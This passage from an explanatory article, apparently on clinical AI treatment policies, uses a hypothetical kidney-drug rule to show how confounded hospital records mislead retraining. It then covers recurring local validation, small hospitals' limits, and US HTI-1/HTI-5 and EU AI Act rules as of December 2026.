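A policy changes the data that staff later use to judge it. If doctors at C followed the kidney disease rule for everyone, there would be no untreated patients to compare with. The hospital could compare mortality before and after it adopted the rule, but it could easily miss the increase from 32.5% to 35%, because with 1,000 patients a year, mortality can differ by up to about 4 points between two years by chance alone.

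If doctors follow the rule for only some patients, the drug can look better than ever. Suppose 100 of C's 1,000 patients are close to death when they arrive, and doctors decide not to give them the drug. The other 900 receive it:

| Patients | Deaths without the drug | What doctors do | Deaths that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 close to death | 75 (75%) | Withhold the drug | 75 (75%) |
| 900 others | 225 (25%) | Give the drug | 270 (30%) |

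The drug kills 45 people a year, but it appears to save 45 lives per hundred patients because mortality in the new records is 30% among treated patients and 75% among untreated ones. A policy retrained on these records would recommend the drug even more strongly.

The hospital could avoid this by continuing to randomise a small share of the patients for whom doctors consider either choice acceptable. That would preserve a fair comparison, although a single hospital might need years to collect enough cases.

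Zhao recommends monitoring which treatments patients receive, how different groups of patients fare, how often doctors override the policy, and whether data quality changes. A large change should lead the hospital to review the policy, withdraw it or test it again. Such monitoring would quickly show that use of the kidney drug had risen at C, but not whether the drug was causing deaths. Saleem and colleagues found that plans for detecting gradual changes in the performance of emergency department software were often weak.

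### The case for repeated local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that hospitals should test a model on their own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. They point out that researchers often choose external datasets for their availability rather than their similarity to the hospitals where the model will be used. They would want to know how a model for predicting readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given how much patients and care differ.

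In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) also expect a prediction model's performance to vary, because patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time.

Youssef and colleagues suggest starting with a hospital's old records, then running the model silently and adjusting it with the data collected. This is good advice for prediction models, but adjusting a treatment policy is riskier. If local doctors give a drug mainly to patients with mild illness, retraining the policy on their records could replace the source hospital's false link between treatment and outcome with a local one.

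Small hospitals may also lack the patients and staff for this work. Youssef and colleagues reply that even a small amount of local data can be valuable. A few dozen patients may be enough to reveal a wrong unit of measurement or a missing laboratory result, but they are too few to measure a treatment's effect. If hospital C had 100 patients with kidney disease a year instead of 1,000, the confidence interval for the drug's effect would run from a 13-point decrease in mortality to a 23-point increase. That range includes both the true harm and the false 7-point benefit.

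Staffing is a problem even for simpler checks. *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes research by Nong's team, which found that local evaluation was more common in US hospitals that had high operating margins or belonged to larger systems. The researchers suggest that other hospitals may do less because of cost and a lack of technical skills. In 2024, 76% of system hospitals that used predictive models had checked the accuracy of most or all of them on local data, compared with 41% of independent hospitals.

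Small hospitals could share staff and run trials together. If they also combine their old records, they need to compare patients within each hospital, or they may repeat the error behind the kidney disease rule.

### US and EU rules in December 2026

US rules for software built into hospital record systems rely mainly on disclosure. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that, since January 2025, certified record software that includes a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, covering its training data, validation and monitoring plans. HTI-1, the rule that introduced this list, also calls for developers to describe how relevant the training data are to the place of use, but it does not require the data to match the hospital's patients. Developers must also assess and manage the tool's risks.

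A new rule, HTI-5, will abolish both requirements. They remain in force until it takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog.

The health department office responsible for the rule argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, and that the safety of algorithms fell under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that the information was mainly for the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety.

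Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. From December 28, a hospital that wants the developers of such a tool to disclose its training data or monitor its performance will have to require this in the contract. The hospital could also ask for treatment and death rates at each source hospital, which would have exposed the problem with the kidney disease rule.

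The EU's AI Act has stricter written requirements, but the main ones for medical software do not apply yet. Article 10 requires the data used to develop high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to take account of the setting where the system will be used. Developers will have to monitor these systems after sale, as will the organisations that use them.

Lawmakers postponed these requirements in 2026. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, updated in October, they will apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2, 2028. Most of the technical standards meant to help developers comply are still unfinished. Until the requirements apply, developers have to follow the EU's existing medical device law, which requires clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale but has no specific rule on training data.

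Even Article 10 might not stop the kidney disease rule. The combined data from hospitals A and B match hospital C's treatment rate and mortality, so they could be judged representative even though they make a harmful drug look helpful.
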